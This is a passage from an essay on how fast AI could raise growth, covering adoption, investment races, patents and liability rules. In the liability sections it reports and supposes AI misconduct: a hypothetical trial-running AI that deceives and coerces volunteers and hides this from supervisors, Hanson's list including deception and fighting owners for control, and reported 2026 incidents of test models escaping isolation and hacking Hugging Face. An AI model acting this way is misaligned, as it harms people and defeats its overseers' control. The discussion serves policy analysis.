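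The company also needed special permission to start. The Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Agreement Between the Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy* (2026) relaxes specific rules for twelve months, and only for the services in the company's proposal. The company may not use its terms of service to escape liability for harm, and this requirement can also slow adoption.

Utah has nevertheless moved fairly quickly. Earlier in 2026 it let an AI system from the company Doctronic renew prescriptions for 192 drugs for chronic conditions. According to Stanford Health Policy's *Utah Steps into Autonomous AI Medicine with Prescription Renewal Pilot Program*, physicians check the first 250 patients in real time and the next 1,000 afterwards. Within a year the state had gone from renewals to new prescriptions, with fewer patients under close review. However, the new prescriptions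 started with acne creams, which are low-risk, and one state's experiment does not show how quickly others will follow.

### Why AI might spread faster

Griliches's results give critics of the slow-adoption view a strong argument. He found that farmers switched faster where hybrids were more profitable. Firms may likewise be slow to adopt a tool that saves 3% of working time but quick to adopt one that does a whole job for a small fraction of the wage. The present pace of adoption would then reflect the modest value of earlier AI systems more than any fixed limit on how fast people change. *AI Is Not Normal Technology* similarly argues that a gradual start does not show that AI will keep behaving like earlier technologies.

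People can also use AI on phones and computers they already own, whereas factories had to install wiring and motors before they could use electricity. Narayanan and Kapoor accept that new abilities now reach users almost instantly, but they think this has made diffusion only slightly faster, because changing habits and organisations takes longer than getting access.

AI could also help with those changes. It can write the software that connects it to a firm's records, teach employees to use it and suggest better procedures. New firms can organise themselves around AI from the start, much as new factories did with electric motors. This should shorten delays caused by a lack of skill or information. It would do less about delays caused by law or conflicting interests, since improving Nolla's software doesn't let the company skip the first 100 approvals.

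The research loop may need very little diffusion, because an AI laboratory can give a new system to its own researchers without waiting for hospitals or schools to adopt it. If the returns to software research, r, are high enough, progress could accelerate inside a few companies while most of the economy has barely changed. Narayanan (2026), in *What will be left for us to work on?*, observes that software engineering and AI research are already having to adapt before other fields. He now says that the normal-technology framework holds unless something like self-improving AI breaks the pattern. He and Kapoor had earlier acknowledged that such a development would make their whole thesis more likely to be wrong. But they still expect outside bottlenecks to limit what a self-improving system could do, since better design alone cannot remove them.

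Slow adoption also spreads a gain over more years without making it smaller. If AI would eventually raise output tenfold, and adoption took 30 years, AI would add about 8 percentage points to annual growth, four times the long-run American growth rate. If adoption took ten years, it would add about 26 points. So if AI spread as slowly as past technologies, the economy could not double every month, but it could still grow far faster than it has before if the eventual gain were large enough.

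## The view that races for unowned opportunities set the pace

Firms that are slow to adopt a technology can still rush to develop it, because nobody owns the right to make a future invention and a firm that waits for the best moment may lose the opportunity to a rival. Robin Hanson argued in 1998 that such races use up much of the extra return that new technology offers. He concluded that a singularity would require a technology that improves almost every kind of investment.

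### How a race uses up the return

Many projects become more attractive with time, because technology improves and markets grow. Someone with the sole right to a project would wait until it paid best. But Hanson (1998) points out in *Is a singularity just around the corner?* that hardly anyone holds a long-term right to a project that has not started. By 1998, Microsoft's control of PC operating systems gave it many profitable investments, but any firm could once have competed for that position, and firms had competed harder because they expected those profits. If latecomers get little, somebody starts a project as soon as it promises the ordinary market return, even if it would pay far more later.

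Haddock's *First Possession versus Optimal Timing* (1986) gives a numerical example. A farmer's labour and equipment earn 200 a year in the east. On an empty western plot they would earn less at first, but the amount rises by 10 each year and eventually reaches 200, which is the best time to move. At a discount rate of 10%, the extra earnings from then on are worth 1,100 at that date. But a farmer who moves one year early gives up only 10 and gets the land, so another moves two years early, and so on. The winner arrives ten years early, when the losses before the best date cancel the gains after it and the race has used up the whole value of the new land.

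Haddock adapted this model from the economist Yoram Barzel, who published it in 1968 to explain why inventions might come too early. Barzel assumed that inventors receive the full benefit of their work, and Abramowicz stresses the importance of this assumption in *Patent Auctions*. If other people get part of the benefit, inventors have less reason to start and may do so too late. Barzel accepted that, on balance, inventions could come either too early or too late.

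Hanson applied the same reasoning to growth. Suppose a new technology will triple the return on a tenth of all projects, and everyone expects it. Investors start those projects earlier and earlier, until the projects earn only the market return. The market return depends on the worst project that anyone still funds, which the technology has not improved, so growth may not change. To raise growth, a technology must raise the return on that worst project, which requires it to be useful almost everywhere.

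Few technologies are broad enough to have a large effect at first. Hanson thought that even free electricity generation would have only a minor initial effect, because most of the price of electricity pays for delivery. The machine workers in his later model might be broad enough.

The argument works best for opportunities that several equal rivals can foresee. The discoverer of an unexpected breakthrough keeps a surplus, and a firm with a safe lead need not hurry. A race uses up only the investors' gain. Haddock's farmer keeps everything the land produces, but when a firm invents something early, its customers also benefit sooner.

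### Hanson's model of investment

Hanson put the argument into four equations. Some letters have different meanings here than in the growth models above:

- **Supply of capital:** r = p + a·g
- **Demand for capital:** A = A(s)
- **Investors' share:** r = i·A
- **Accounting:** g + n = s·A

Consumption per person grows at rate g, and population grows at rate n. Savings, s, are the share of all capital that people use to make more capital, including skills and research. A is the total return on the worst project funded at that level of savings, and r is the market rate of return, which goes to investors. Internality, i, is the investors' share of the total return. The discount rate p measures impatience, and a measures risk aversion, or how quickly extra consumption loses value as people get richer.

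Combining the first, third and fourth equations gives

g = (s·p − i·n)/(i − a·s)

The formula printed in the paper is slightly different. At Hanson's values (p = 3%, n = 1.4%, a = 1 and i = 0.5), it gives total growth, g + n.

| Savings (s) | Total return required (A) | Market rate of return (r) | Growth per person (g) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 34% | 10% | 5% | 2% |
| 45% | 32% | 16% | 13% |
| 49% | 160% | 80% | 77% |

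The first row describes the world economy of 1995. Growth rises steeply in the later rows because growth and returns reinforce each other. People who expect to be richer care less about extra income in the future, so one more percentage point of growth makes them demand one more point of return. Investors keep only half of what a project yields, so the total return must rise by two points. Those two points add 0.68 points to growth if savings are 34%, and 0.98 points if savings are 49%, which is almost as much as the original one-point increase.

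In general, each point of growth supports another s/i points, and growth explodes as s/i approaches 1. Savings cannot exceed 100%, so explosive growth requires i to be below 1, meaning that investment benefits outsiders on balance. If projects mostly took business from rivals, i might be 1.5, and even savings of 100% would correspond to growth of only 1.8% a year.

Technology may not offer the returns in the table. Investors fund the best projects first, so the return on the worst project they fund normally falls as they save more. For fast growth, that return must instead rise from 10% to 160% while savings grow by almost half. Savings must also settle just below i, and Hanson wrote that he had chosen 0.5 "somewhat arbitrarily".

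He nevertheless thought that the accumulation of many technologies might bring fast growth around 2150. He estimated that s/i had risen from 13% in 1750 to 68% in 1995, and extended the trend to 100%. But he had used the model itself to calculate these ratios from past growth rates, so the trend mostly restates the fact that growth had sped up. The trend has not continued, because population growth had fallen to about 1% by 2020. Even if income per person still grows 2% a year, the same calculation now gives a ratio of 60%.

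### Patents as claims to future projects

Giving someone the project in advance would prevent the race. Barzel suggested in a footnote that governments could auction the right to develop an innovation. Kitch (1977), in *The Nature and Function of the Patent System*, replied that patents already work this way. He compared them to mineral claims in the American West. A prospector who found traces of ore on public land could claim the exclusive right to mine there, without showing that the mine would be profitable.

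Inventors, too, often get a patent long before they have a useful product. The inventor of xerography could claim the whole process when it made only poor copies, and anyone who later built a much better machine would infringe the patent. Kitch called the opportunity to develop such an idea a prospect. In his view, an early patent lets one owner set the pace of development and coordinate other firms' work on the idea.

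The economists Donald McFetridge and Douglas Smith objected in 1980 that firms would race for the patent instead. Duffy (2004), in *Rethinking the Prospect Theory of Patents*, accepts that they would, but argues that the race benefits the public. A patent that starts earlier also expires earlier, so customers pay monopoly prices for less time. The legal scholar Mark Lemley raises a more basic problem in *The Myth of the Sole Inventor*, which argues that two or more teams invent almost every important technology at nearly the same time. If several teams are about to reach an idea anyway, society gains little by giving one of them control over it.

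Very large rewards for winning can also slow a whole field. In the model in *Strategic Concealment in Innovation Races* (Kim and Poggi, 2025), they encourage firms to hide intermediate discoveries that could help their rivals. Haddock argues for limited rights because a shorter patent gives firms less to gain by starting too early. He would still keep patents, since without them nobody would pay to look for unknown inventions. Auctions work well for the sea floor, which officials can describe in advance, but less well for ideas that no one has had yet. Abramowicz also concludes that patents are probably better than auctions for most inventions.

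### Races to build AI

A race to build advanced AI may also risk a disaster that hurts every competitor, which Hanson's model leaves out. *Racing to the precipice*, an early model by Stuart Armstrong and colleagues, describes several teams competing to build the first powerful AI. Each can go faster by taking fewer precautions. The danger grows with the number of teams, their hostility to one another, and how much they know about each other's progress.

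A more recent paper, *Racing to Ruin* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026), finds that information can reduce the danger because it lets rivals respond to each other. It models two firms that develop a technology until each decides to stop for good. Further development raises a firm's profits but may cause a disaster that permanently ends both firms' profits. Suppose another year of work would raise a firm's profits by 10%. If the risk of disaster that year is 5%, the firm continues whatever its rival does, but at 15% it prefers to stop if its rival stops too.

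When each firm can see immediately when the other stops, both stop by the time the risk outweighs the gain. If they find out too slowly, they may race until disaster strikes. A firm that thinks its rival will never stop also has little reason to stop first. Better monitoring doesn't always help, because it can tempt each firm to wait for the other to stop first.

*Cooperating against Catastrophe* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026) models firms that can pause and restart while safety research catches up. The firms race when risk is low, and the leader pauses when risk is high. At intermediate risk, either outcome can persist, depending on what the firms expect of each other. Pausing is harder to sustain if a firm can hide its newest systems for a while, because that firm can build a larger lead before its rival reacts.

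The heads of the leading laboratories describe the problem in similar terms. Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind said in January 2026 that he thought he would support a pause if every competitor joined it. Dario Amodei of Anthropic agreed but said an enforceable agreement would be very hard to reach. In September Amodei called for slower development, and Hassabis, Sam Altman and Elon Musk voiced support. These statements fit the model, but they are easy to make.

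Gan (2026), in *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI*, estimates how much racing could matter. In his example, three racing laboratories take 18 months to get from AI that automates machine-learning engineering to AI that surpasses human scientists in every field. Under a common rule on the share of computing power they use for research, they would take 69 months, and the probability of catastrophe would fall from 75% to about 4% because safety researchers would have more time. Racing laboratories go too fast mainly because each wants to win the market, but also because each bears only part of the risk that its speed creates.

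These numbers illustrate a mechanism and are not forecasts. Gan takes the 18 months and the 75% from a published scenario, then adjusts the strength of competition until his laboratories choose that speed. He therefore assumes the fast race and calculates only the slower alternative. If the scenario had given less than about 13 months instead of 18, no strength of competition would make the laboratories choose that speed.

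The policy results depend less on the exact figures. Slowing down one laboratory alone achieves much less than a rule that applies to all of them. If every laboratory published its findings immediately, none could get ahead and all would slow down, but in practice laboratories publish only some of their findings, and they publish them late. In September 2026, six AI and chip companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, which commits them to safety controls and audits. Gan expects the accord to have no effect on the race because it does not limit speed.

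Two other studies look at why competitors accept so much risk. *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (2025) describes conditions in which two rivals race even though each expects to end up worse off. If a catastrophe would hurt both equally no matter who caused it, it doesn't affect the choice between going first and letting the other go first. In a laboratory game, *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (2026) found that participants who were behind chose the unsafe option more often. They also responded to their opponent's last move. The results give some support to the idea that close races are dangerous, but the players had no company or reputation to lose.

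### Who can own an advance in AI

The law gives AI developers some control over what they have built, but almost none over the next advance. No one can reserve the right to train a better model, so the opportunity stays open to any laboratory with enough chips and skilled people. But the law does affect internality, the share of the return that the developer keeps.

Trade secrets are the main protection for training methods and unpublished models. The US Defend Trade Secrets Act of 2016 forbids theft, but it allows a rival to discover the same method independently or by taking a product apart. California, home to several of the leading laboratories, refuses to enforce most agreements that bar employees from joining a competitor. Researchers who leave can lawfully take their general skill and experience with them, but not secret files.

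Patents have so far given AI developers little control over the field. Google patented the transformer, the design behind most large language models, but this did not stop OpenAI and others from building on it. This fits poorly with Kitch's theory, in which the owner of such a patent would have managed the whole field. American courts also limit what developers can patent. In *Recentive Analytics v. Fox* (2025), a federal appeals court rejected patents that only applied established machine-learning methods to a new kind of data.

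The same court held in *Thaler v. Vidal* (2022) that only a human can be an inventor under American law. People can patent inventions they make with AI's help, but no one can patent an invention that an AI system conceives entirely by itself. If AI did most research, companies might therefore rely more on secrecy, which would slow the spread of ideas to other researchers.

Some developers publish their models' weights, the numbers that training produces. They give up secrecy but can still attach conditions. Meta's Llama licences, for example, require companies with more than 700 million monthly users to ask for permission. It is unclear how far copyright supports such conditions, because American copyright requires a human author and an algorithm sets the weights.

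A competitor can also copy some of a model's abilities without seeing its weights, by asking it many questions and training another system on the answers. This is called distillation. OpenAI and Anthropic forbid it in their terms of service, but a contract binds only those who accept it, and copyright protects machine-written answers weakly or not at all. In February 2026 Anthropic accused three Chinese laboratories of distilling its models through thousands of fraudulent accounts. Distillation lets followers catch up cheaply, which lowers the leader's reward for going first.

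Copyright in training data raises the opposite question, whether developers owe part of their return to others. American law allows some copying without permission as "fair use", and judges applied it differently in 2025:

- In *Thomson Reuters v. Ross Intelligence*, a judge rejected the defence for a company that had used legal summaries to train a competing search tool.
- In *Bartz v. Anthropic*, a judge found that training on lawfully bought books was fair use, but that keeping a library of pirated copies was not. Anthropic agreed to pay $1.5 billion to settle, or about $3,000 per book.
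- In *Kadrey v. Meta*, a judge ruled for Meta but suggested that authors could win with better evidence that AI-written books harm their sales.

Rulings by trial judges do not bind other courts. European Union law lets companies copy lawfully accessible works for data analysis unless the owner has opted out. Payments for data make AI more expensive to develop, but the amounts so far are small for the largest companies.

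Market data show that a developer has little time to profit from a model. Zhang, Zhang and Xu (2026), in *The Economic Depreciation of Artificial Intelligence Capital*, tracked weekly sales on OpenRouter, a marketplace for AI models. A leading model loses half its revenue share within twelve weeks and 96% within a year, and newer models from rivals gain four fifths of the lost share. A developer's lead in the ability to make good models lasts longer, shrinking by roughly 40% to 50% a year. Software makers can switch between models unusually easily on OpenRouter, so models probably keep large corporate clients for longer.

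These data also allow a rough check of Hanson's condition that investment must benefit outsiders. A better model takes business from rivals, but it also gives buyers benefits they don't pay for. Zhang and colleagues find that the lost business is worth about three quarters of those benefits. Society therefore gains about 17% more from an improvement than the developer does, so i is about 0.85.

The condition holds, though only for one industry. Zhang and colleagues conclude that the race involves too little investment, while Gan finds that it is too fast. They disagree mainly because Zhang and colleagues leave out the risk of catastrophe, which would count as harm to outsiders and raise i, perhaps above 1.

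### Whether incentives leave any choice

If rivals will seize any opportunity a firm declines, the firm's decision may seem not to matter. Barnett, Besiroglu and Erdil (2025) take this idea further than anyone discussed so far. In *The future of AI is already written*, they argue that physical constraints and economic incentives determine which technologies people develop and in roughly what order. On this view, AI that replaces all human labour will come whatever anyone chooses. They have an interest in this conclusion, since their company, Mechanize, aims for "full automation of all work" (quoted in Dyos, 2025, *A tech founder is getting skewered online*) and the essay ends by inviting engineers to apply for jobs.

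Supporters of this view first cite simultaneous invention. Charles Hall and Paul Héroult independently found the same way to make aluminium in 1886, and lawyers for Alexander Graham Bell and Elisha Gray filed papers for the telephone on the same day. These cases are good evidence that few inventions depend on one person, but weaker evidence of what happens when a law changes every inventor's incentives at once.

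They also point out that the Aztecs and the Spanish both had irrigation, cities, currency and professional armies after more than 10,000 years apart. But in 1519 the Aztecs had no iron tools or wheeled transport, and Kremer's example of Tasmania shows that an isolated society can lack even the tools of its nearest neighbours. So societies may tend towards similar technologies but reach them thousands of years apart.

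The essay also considers technologies that governments have restrained. It argues that countries could give up nuclear power because coal and gas did the same job at a similar price. Human cloning is a real exception, but its benefits would take decades to appear, so countries have given up little by banning it. The essay claims that restraint fails when a technology offers a quick and overwhelming advantage. Its main example is nuclear weapons, and it also cites American controls on strong encryption, which collapsed within about five years in the 1990s.

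Nuclear weapons support the claim only in part. President Kennedy warned in 1963 that as many as 25 countries might have them in the 1970s. Nine have them today, and South Africa built several and then dismantled them. Germany and Japan could have built them long ago but chose not to, partly because treaties and American protection reduced what they would gain from a bomb. Biological weapons are a better example for Mechanize, since the Soviet Union signed the 1972 treaty banning them and then secretly ran a vast programme.

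AI resembles the hard cases in some ways. It could bring large and fairly quick gains, it has no close substitute, and software is easier to copy than a uranium plant. But the most advanced models still need enormous numbers of chips, which governments can count and control more easily than they could control encryption programs.

Barnett and colleagues concede that governments can delay or regulate a technology, and claim only that they cannot give up a transformative one for good. This concession matters for the pace of growth because patents, treaties and export controls are among the incentives that firms respond to. A society that changes them can change when a technology arrives, even if it cannot prevent the technology from arriving.

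## The view that liability rules steer and slow development

Liability rules are among the incentives that a society can change. They determine who pays when a technology harms someone, and so whether its developer treats that harm as a cost.

Suppose an AI project would return $100 million to its investors and bring other people $50 million of benefits and $70 million of harm. Its total return is $80 million. A company that pays for none of the harm will build the project even if it costs $90 million, which is more than society gains from it. A company that pays for all of the harm keeps only $30 million, so it will reject the project if it costs $60 million, even though building it would leave society $20 million better off. Internality (i), the investors' share of the total return, is 1.25 without liability and 0.375 with full liability. The incentive is right when i is 1, which requires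 the company to pay for the harm and also receive the benefits.

In *Tort Law Should Be the Centerpiece of AI Governance* (2024), the law professor Gabriel Weil argues that the main problem with advanced AI is harm that its developers don't pay for. Economists usually recommend taxing such harm. A tax works well for carbon dioxide because every ton does roughly the same damage and nobody can trace a particular flood to a particular chimney. With AI, nobody can measure how much risk each decision in a laboratory adds, but people can often trace an injury to a particular system. Weil therefore prefers tort law, which would make developers pay for injuries after they happen.

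### Negligence and strict liability

Under negligence, an injurer pays only if they were careless, while strict liability makes them pay regardless of care. Drivers mostly face negligence. Weil explains in *Your AI Breaks It?* that people who blast with dynamite or keep pet tigers face strict liability because these activities are uncommon and dangerous even when done carefully.

In 1980 the economist Steven Shavell compared the two rules' effects on how carefully people act and how much of an activity they do. Suppose a company rents out AI agents, and each contract causes outsiders an average of $100,000 of harm. Precautions costing $20,000 per contract would reduce that harm to $40,000.

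| Rule | Does the company take precautions? | Its cost per contract | Contracts it accepts |
|---|---|---|---|
| No liability | No | Nothing | All |
| Negligence | Yes | $20,000 | Those worth more than $20,000 |
| Strict liability | Yes | $60,000 | Those worth more than $60,000 |

Both rules lead to the same precautions. Under negligence, though, the careful company owes nothing for the remaining $40,000 of harm, so it accepts some contracts worth less than the $60,000 they cost society. A court could treat accepting those contracts as careless too, but courts rarely ask whether a careful company should have done less business.

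Weil adds that negligence law requires only well-established precautions. Nobody yet knows how to make very capable AI reliably safe, so he wants developers to look for new methods. Strict liability rewards them for any method that reduces harm. It also spares courts from judging what counts as reasonable care in a highly technical field.

Ketan Ramakrishnan (2026), in *Tort Law at the Frontier of Artificial Intelligence*, defends negligence, partly because AI benefits people who do not pay for it. If each contract in the example gave outsiders $50,000 of benefits, its net cost to society would be only $10,000. Negligence, with its threshold of $20,000, would then lead to an amount of activity much closer to the right one than strict liability would. Weil replies that governments should reward such benefits directly, with grants, tax credits or prizes, rather than excuse developers from paying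 for harm. This is the better solution if governments can identify the benefits and pay roughly the right amount for them. If they cannot, strict liability may slow useful as well as dangerous development.

### Firms that cannot pay

Liability deters a company only up to the value of what it owns. Suppose a company worth $1 billion has a 1% chance of causing a disaster that costs $100 billion. The expected harm is $1 billion, but the company can lose only what it is worth, so its expected payment is $10 million. Liability gives it no reason to spend more than $10 million on removing the risk, although removing it is worth a hundred times as much to society. Lawyers describe people and firms that cannot pay what they might owe as "judgment-proof".

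Strict liability can work worse than negligence here. Suppose a company expects to pay $10 million in damages, and a precaution that costs $6 million would halve the risk. Under strict liability, the precaution saves the company only $5 million, so the company won't take it. Under negligence, if courts require the precaution, taking it frees the company from liability and saves the full $10 million.

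Users can be judgment-proof too. *Insuring Emerging Risks from AI* (Weil, Pistillo and colleagues, 2024) gives the example of terrorists who use AI to build a weapon. Courts could hold them liable but would probably find little to seize. The worst disasters might also leave no working courts.

### Weil's damages for near misses

Weil would make developers pay for the risk of a catastrophe when a smaller accident reveals it. He imagines an AI system that runs a trial of a risky new drug. It cannot find enough volunteers honestly, so it deceives and coerces people into joining and hides this from its supervisors. A hundred of them suffer harm worth $100,000 each, or $10 million in total. A jury then finds that deploying the system carried a 0.2% chance of a catastrophe costing $1 trillion. The expected cost of that risk is 0.002 × $1 trillion = $2 billion. The company would pay each victim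 $100,000 in compensation plus $20 million in punitive damages, an equal share of the $2 billion.

The full formula for one victim's punitive damages is

N × (C_P / C_T) × (E_P / E_A)

Here N is the expected harm from disasters too large for anyone to compensate, C_P is the victim's own loss, and C_T is all the expected harm that the company could compensate. E_P measures how much precautions against the victim's kind of injury would also reduce the risk of catastrophe, and E_A is the average of that figure over all the injuries the company could compensate. In the drug trial, N is $2 billion and each victim suffered 1% of the compensable harm, so the award is $20 million if E_P/E_A is 1. If precautions against this kind of injury reduced the risk of catastrophe only half as much as average, the award would be $10 million. Weil gives E_P/E_A heavy weight because companies could otherwise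 prevent the small accidents that serve as warnings and leave the risk of catastrophe almost unchanged.

American law would have to change first. Courts usually award punitive damages only for malice or recklessness, and they rarely allow those damages to be a high multiple of the compensation. In this example the ratio would be 200 to 1. Weil thinks state courts or legislatures could relax both limits. Juries would also have to estimate the chance of a disaster that did not happen. Weil replies that regulators have to make the same estimate before they have seen how the system fails.

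Weil would also require developers to carry liability insurance, with more cover for more dangerous systems. An insurer would examine the risk before release, and a company could not deploy the system without either insurance or proof that it had enough money of its own. Liability in this form could delay a technology directly. His original proposal, *Tort Law as a Tool for Mitigating Catastrophic Risk from Artificial Intelligence* (Weil 2024), would put part of the punitive damages into a fund for AI safety.

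Weil rejects the American approach to nuclear power as a model for AI liability. The Price-Anderson Act of 1957 requires operators to buy insurance but caps their liability, so the public bears the risk of damage above the cap. He thinks this can make sense for reactors, since engineers know how to make them safe, but not for AI, because he most wants developers to reduce the largest risks.

### Hanson's formula

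Hanson proposed a simpler calculation in *Foom Liability*, a post on his blog Overcoming Bias. "Foom" is a nickname for a sudden takeoff in which an AI system improves itself very quickly, escapes its owners' control and kills everyone. Hanson considers this unlikely, but he wanted a policy that would help greatly if the risk is high and cost little if it is low. Damages would be

D = (M + H)·F^N

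H is the harm to the victims. M and F are numbers that lawmakers choose in advance, with M above 0 and F above 1. N has a different meaning from Weil's N. It is the number of these eight conditions that contributed to the harm:

- The system was improving itself.
- It acted as an agent.
- It could do a wide range of tasks.
- It deceived people intentionally.
- Its owners monitored it negligently.
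- Its values had changed greatly.
- It fought its owners for control of itself.
- It stole property from people other than its owners.

Each condition multiplies the damages by F. If M and H add up to $10 million, the formula gives these results:

| Conditions (N) | Damages if F = 2 | Damages if F = 3 |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | $10 million | $10 million |
| 2 | $40 million | $90 million |
| 4 | $160 million | $810 million |
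| 8 | $2.56 billion | $65.6 billion |

Hanson would make this liability strict because nobody knows how much care is enough, and he would require insurance because the damages could exceed a company's wealth. He later added that much of the money should go to a broader group than the victims. Eliezer Yudkowsky, who expects a disaster of this kind, said he could see the rule helping if every country enforced it.

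A court could apply Hanson's formula without estimating the probability of a catastrophe, and developers could work out their exposure in advance. But the formula is crude because it weights every condition equally, although fighting for control is surely a worse sign than being able to do many tasks. Most current AI agents already meet two of the conditions, because they act as agents and have a wide range of uses. With F at 2, their developers could owe four times the basic amount for an ordinary mistake.

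### If near misses are rare

Both proposals need accidents that are serious enough to reach a court but small enough for the company to pay the damages. Hanson expects many such accidents for every true disaster, because a disaster requires many things to go wrong together. For example, a system might try to hide its plans and fail, or escape but be unable to do much damage.

Damages must be much larger when accidents are rare. In Weil's drug trial, $2 billion is the right amount if the harm to volunteers is certain to happen and reach court. If only one deployment in ten led to a lawsuit, the award would have to be $20 billion to give the company the same incentive. Weil's formula allows for this, because C_T is the expected harm and falls as accidents get rarer. But if only one deployment in a thousand led to a lawsuit, the award would have to be $2 trillion, which no company could pay,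 so the judgment-proof problem would return.

Weil accepts that liability deters only disasters that are associated with smaller, more likely accidents. He sees no strong reason to expect such accidents to be rare, and an incident in 2026 gives him some support. OpenAI's *Democratic governance of frontier AI, part II* describes how the company's models, during internal security tests, got past the controls meant to isolate them and broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. The data they reached were fairly harmless, but Porcaro (2026), in *Advanced AI Is Ultrahazardous. Let’s Treat It That Way*, points out that the models could have hit more sensitive targets. He argues that courts should apply strict liability to advanced AI, as they do to other very hazardous activities. The incident shows that present systems can fail visibly without causing a catastrophe,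 but it is weaker evidence about a future system that could hide its aims until nobody could stop it.

Lawsuits cannot address some other harms. Suppose Meta publishes a model, Chinese laboratories learn from it, and OpenAI responds by releasing its next system with less testing. Weil says no court would hold Meta responsible if OpenAI's system then hurt someone. Liability therefore does little about the harm a developer causes by speeding up a race. Liability also depends on other countries enforcing similar rules, since developers could otherwise move to a more lenient country.

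### What else liability might discourage

Ramakrishnan's most troubling objection is that liability can discourage developers from looking for risks. If a company investigates a danger and writes down what it finds, it creates evidence for a future plaintiff, whereas if it never looks, it may be able to say that it could not have known. Yet society relies on developers to discover most of these risks, because they know their systems best.

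Strict liability partly addresses this problem, since a company that must pay in any case saves money by finding a fault early. But its records could still help a plaintiff prove what caused an injury or increase punitive damages. Ramakrishnan concludes that no change in liability rules can solve the problem. He wants government bodies or neutral experts to check developers' safety work before anything goes wrong.

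Immunity from lawsuits would remove developers' reason for secrecy. Haykel (2025), in *The Stick, the Carrot, and the Net*, describes a bargain in which developers gain protection from lawsuits if they accept outside audits and disclose how they work. He also considers funds that compensate victims quickly without deciding who was at fault. But under either arrangement, a company has less reason to exceed the auditors' or the fund's safety requirements.

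Mark Geistfeld's objection concerns ordinary injuries. In *Insurability and Liability for AI-Caused Harms* (Geistfeld 2026), he points out that many injured people already have health insurance. If the company's liability insurance covers the same injuries, customers pay for both policies, because the company passes its premiums on in its prices. If strict liability prevents $10 of injuries per customer each year but adds $15 of insurance costs to the price, customers are $5 worse off, even though the product is safer. The argument is weaker for bystanders, who don't buy the product, and for disasters too large for ordinary insurance.

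Kyle Logue (2026), in *Enterprise Liability for (Some) AI*, draws a different conclusion from the same insurance market. Health insurers do not charge people more for using risky AI products, so customers have little reason to avoid them. He proposes that manufacturers and deployers pay for all physical injuries from self-driving cars, medical AI and robots, whoever was at fault. A federal scheme modelled on workers' compensation would pay fixed benefits and replace lawsuits over those injuries. He sets three conditions for such a rule:

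1. The company can prevent the harm more cheaply than anyone else who would respond to the incentive.
2. Customers would not respond to it.
3. The remaining risk is one that insurers can spread.

Financial advice fails the third condition because a market crash hits every client at once. Logue would therefore hold financial and legal AI to a high standard of care without making its providers guarantee the result. Rules like his would steer development as well as slow it, since a robot maker would pay even for accidents that reasonable care could not prevent, while the maker of an AI adviser would not pay for clients' losses in a falling market.

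Dean Ball, a writer on AI policy, fears that liability would have a broader effect. He argues in Hyperdimensional's *How Should AI Liability Work? (Part II)* that software grew so fast partly because its makers rarely had to pay for harm. They sell it "as is", with contracts that disclaim responsibility, while American courts stopped accepting such disclaimers for physical products decades ago. He notes that the law also shields Covid vaccines, rocket launches and social media from lawsuits.

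These examples show that protection and innovation often go together, but not whether one causes the other. Software may have escaped liability because it seldom injured anyone physically, and studies of other industries find that liability sometimes reduces innovation and sometimes encourages it. Unclear liability can also slow adoption. Ball quotes Satya Nadella, the head of Microsoft, who thinks legal questions may limit AI's power more than anything else, because nobody can deploy these systems until a person or company accepts responsibility for them. Clear rules, even strict ones, might speed up some uses.

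Ball doubts the protection will last for AI, and is not sure it should. He suggests a safe harbour as one compromise, in which companies that follow agreed safety practices cannot be sued. Another is to let AI systems negotiate a separate contract for each commercial use, with better terms for a florist than for a hospital, in exchange for protection from lawsuits. A contract between a developer and its customer does not bind an injured bystander, so lawmakers would have to require payments to outsiders. He also accepts these contracts would not handle catastrophes, and thinks liability alone gives managers only a weak incentive to prevent them.

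Kahn (2026), in *Strict liability is gaining traction as an idea for forcing AI companies*, warns that strict liability could also reduce open-source development and push AI companies into their customers' businesses. Both effects are plausible, because a developer that pays for every misuse has good reason to keep control of its models or to do its customers' work itself.

### American law in December 2026

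Existing American law is closer to Ramakrishnan's preference than to Weil's. Negligence is the only kind of tort liability that clearly applies to AI developers. Makers of products can also be strictly liable for some defects, but no state's courts have clearly settled whether software is a product or a service. The duty of care in negligence law rarely covers purely financial loss, so a customer defrauded by a careless developer's AI sales agent may have no claim. Ramakrishnan wants courts to extend that duty, and to let juries infer carelessness when a model has clearly malfunctioned. California has barred defendants from arguing that they are not liable because the AI acted autonomously.

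Prosecutors and injured users are now testing the law in court. The attorneys general of eight states sued OpenAI on 14 October 2026, following Florida in June. Bernard and Hendrix (2026), in *Another Week of Lawsuits Piling Up at OpenAI*, report that the main charge is that the company called its products safe when they were harmful, particularly to children. The alleged harms include encouraging delusions, giving dangerous medical advice and helping with suicide or violence. OpenAI replied that it has built protections for children into ChatGPT, according to Fortune's *States sue OpenAI, saying it gives life to 'cyberhacking agents'* (2026). A ruling on misleading safety claims would not settle who pays when an AI system causes an accident, but Iowa's suit includes a separate count over the testing of autonomous agents. California reportedly sued on 16 November over agents that escaped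 their test environments, but the source, Hetzscholdt's *California sued OpenAI* (2026), is an analysis written by ChatGPT.

OpenAI also faces a lawsuit over its agents' attacks, and Anthropic has warned that liability for autonomous AI is legally unsettled, as Kovacs (2026) reports in *Anthropic Flags AI Agent Liability Risks as OpenAI Faces Hacking Lawsuit*. Senators from both parties want the makers and users of advanced models to face civil and criminal liability, according to Law360's *Senate Panel Seeks To Hold AI Giants Liable For Rogue Hacks*.

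Insurers have moved faster than lawmakers. Since January 2026, American insurers have had a standard clause that excludes injuries and damage caused by generative AI from general business policies. *ISO's generative AI exclusion is already on thousands of CGL policies* (Rosanes 2026) reports that five large insurers had filed to use it or something similar by April, and that a review of state filings found 2,369 exclusions in force across 49 states by the middle of the year. As of August, no insurance product approved by state regulators replaced the lost cover, according to *The AI clause that may already be on your contractor client's policy* (Rosanes 2026). Some British insurers have instead begun to state explicitly that they cover AI, according to *UK Carriers Tackle 'Silent AI' In Policy Updates* (Law360).

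The exclusions mainly affect ordinary businesses that use AI, so they are more likely to slow adoption than research. But they also raise a problem for Weil and Hanson. If insurers will not cover advanced AI at an affordable price, compulsory insurance would stop every developer that cannot set aside enough of its own money.

### The new European rules

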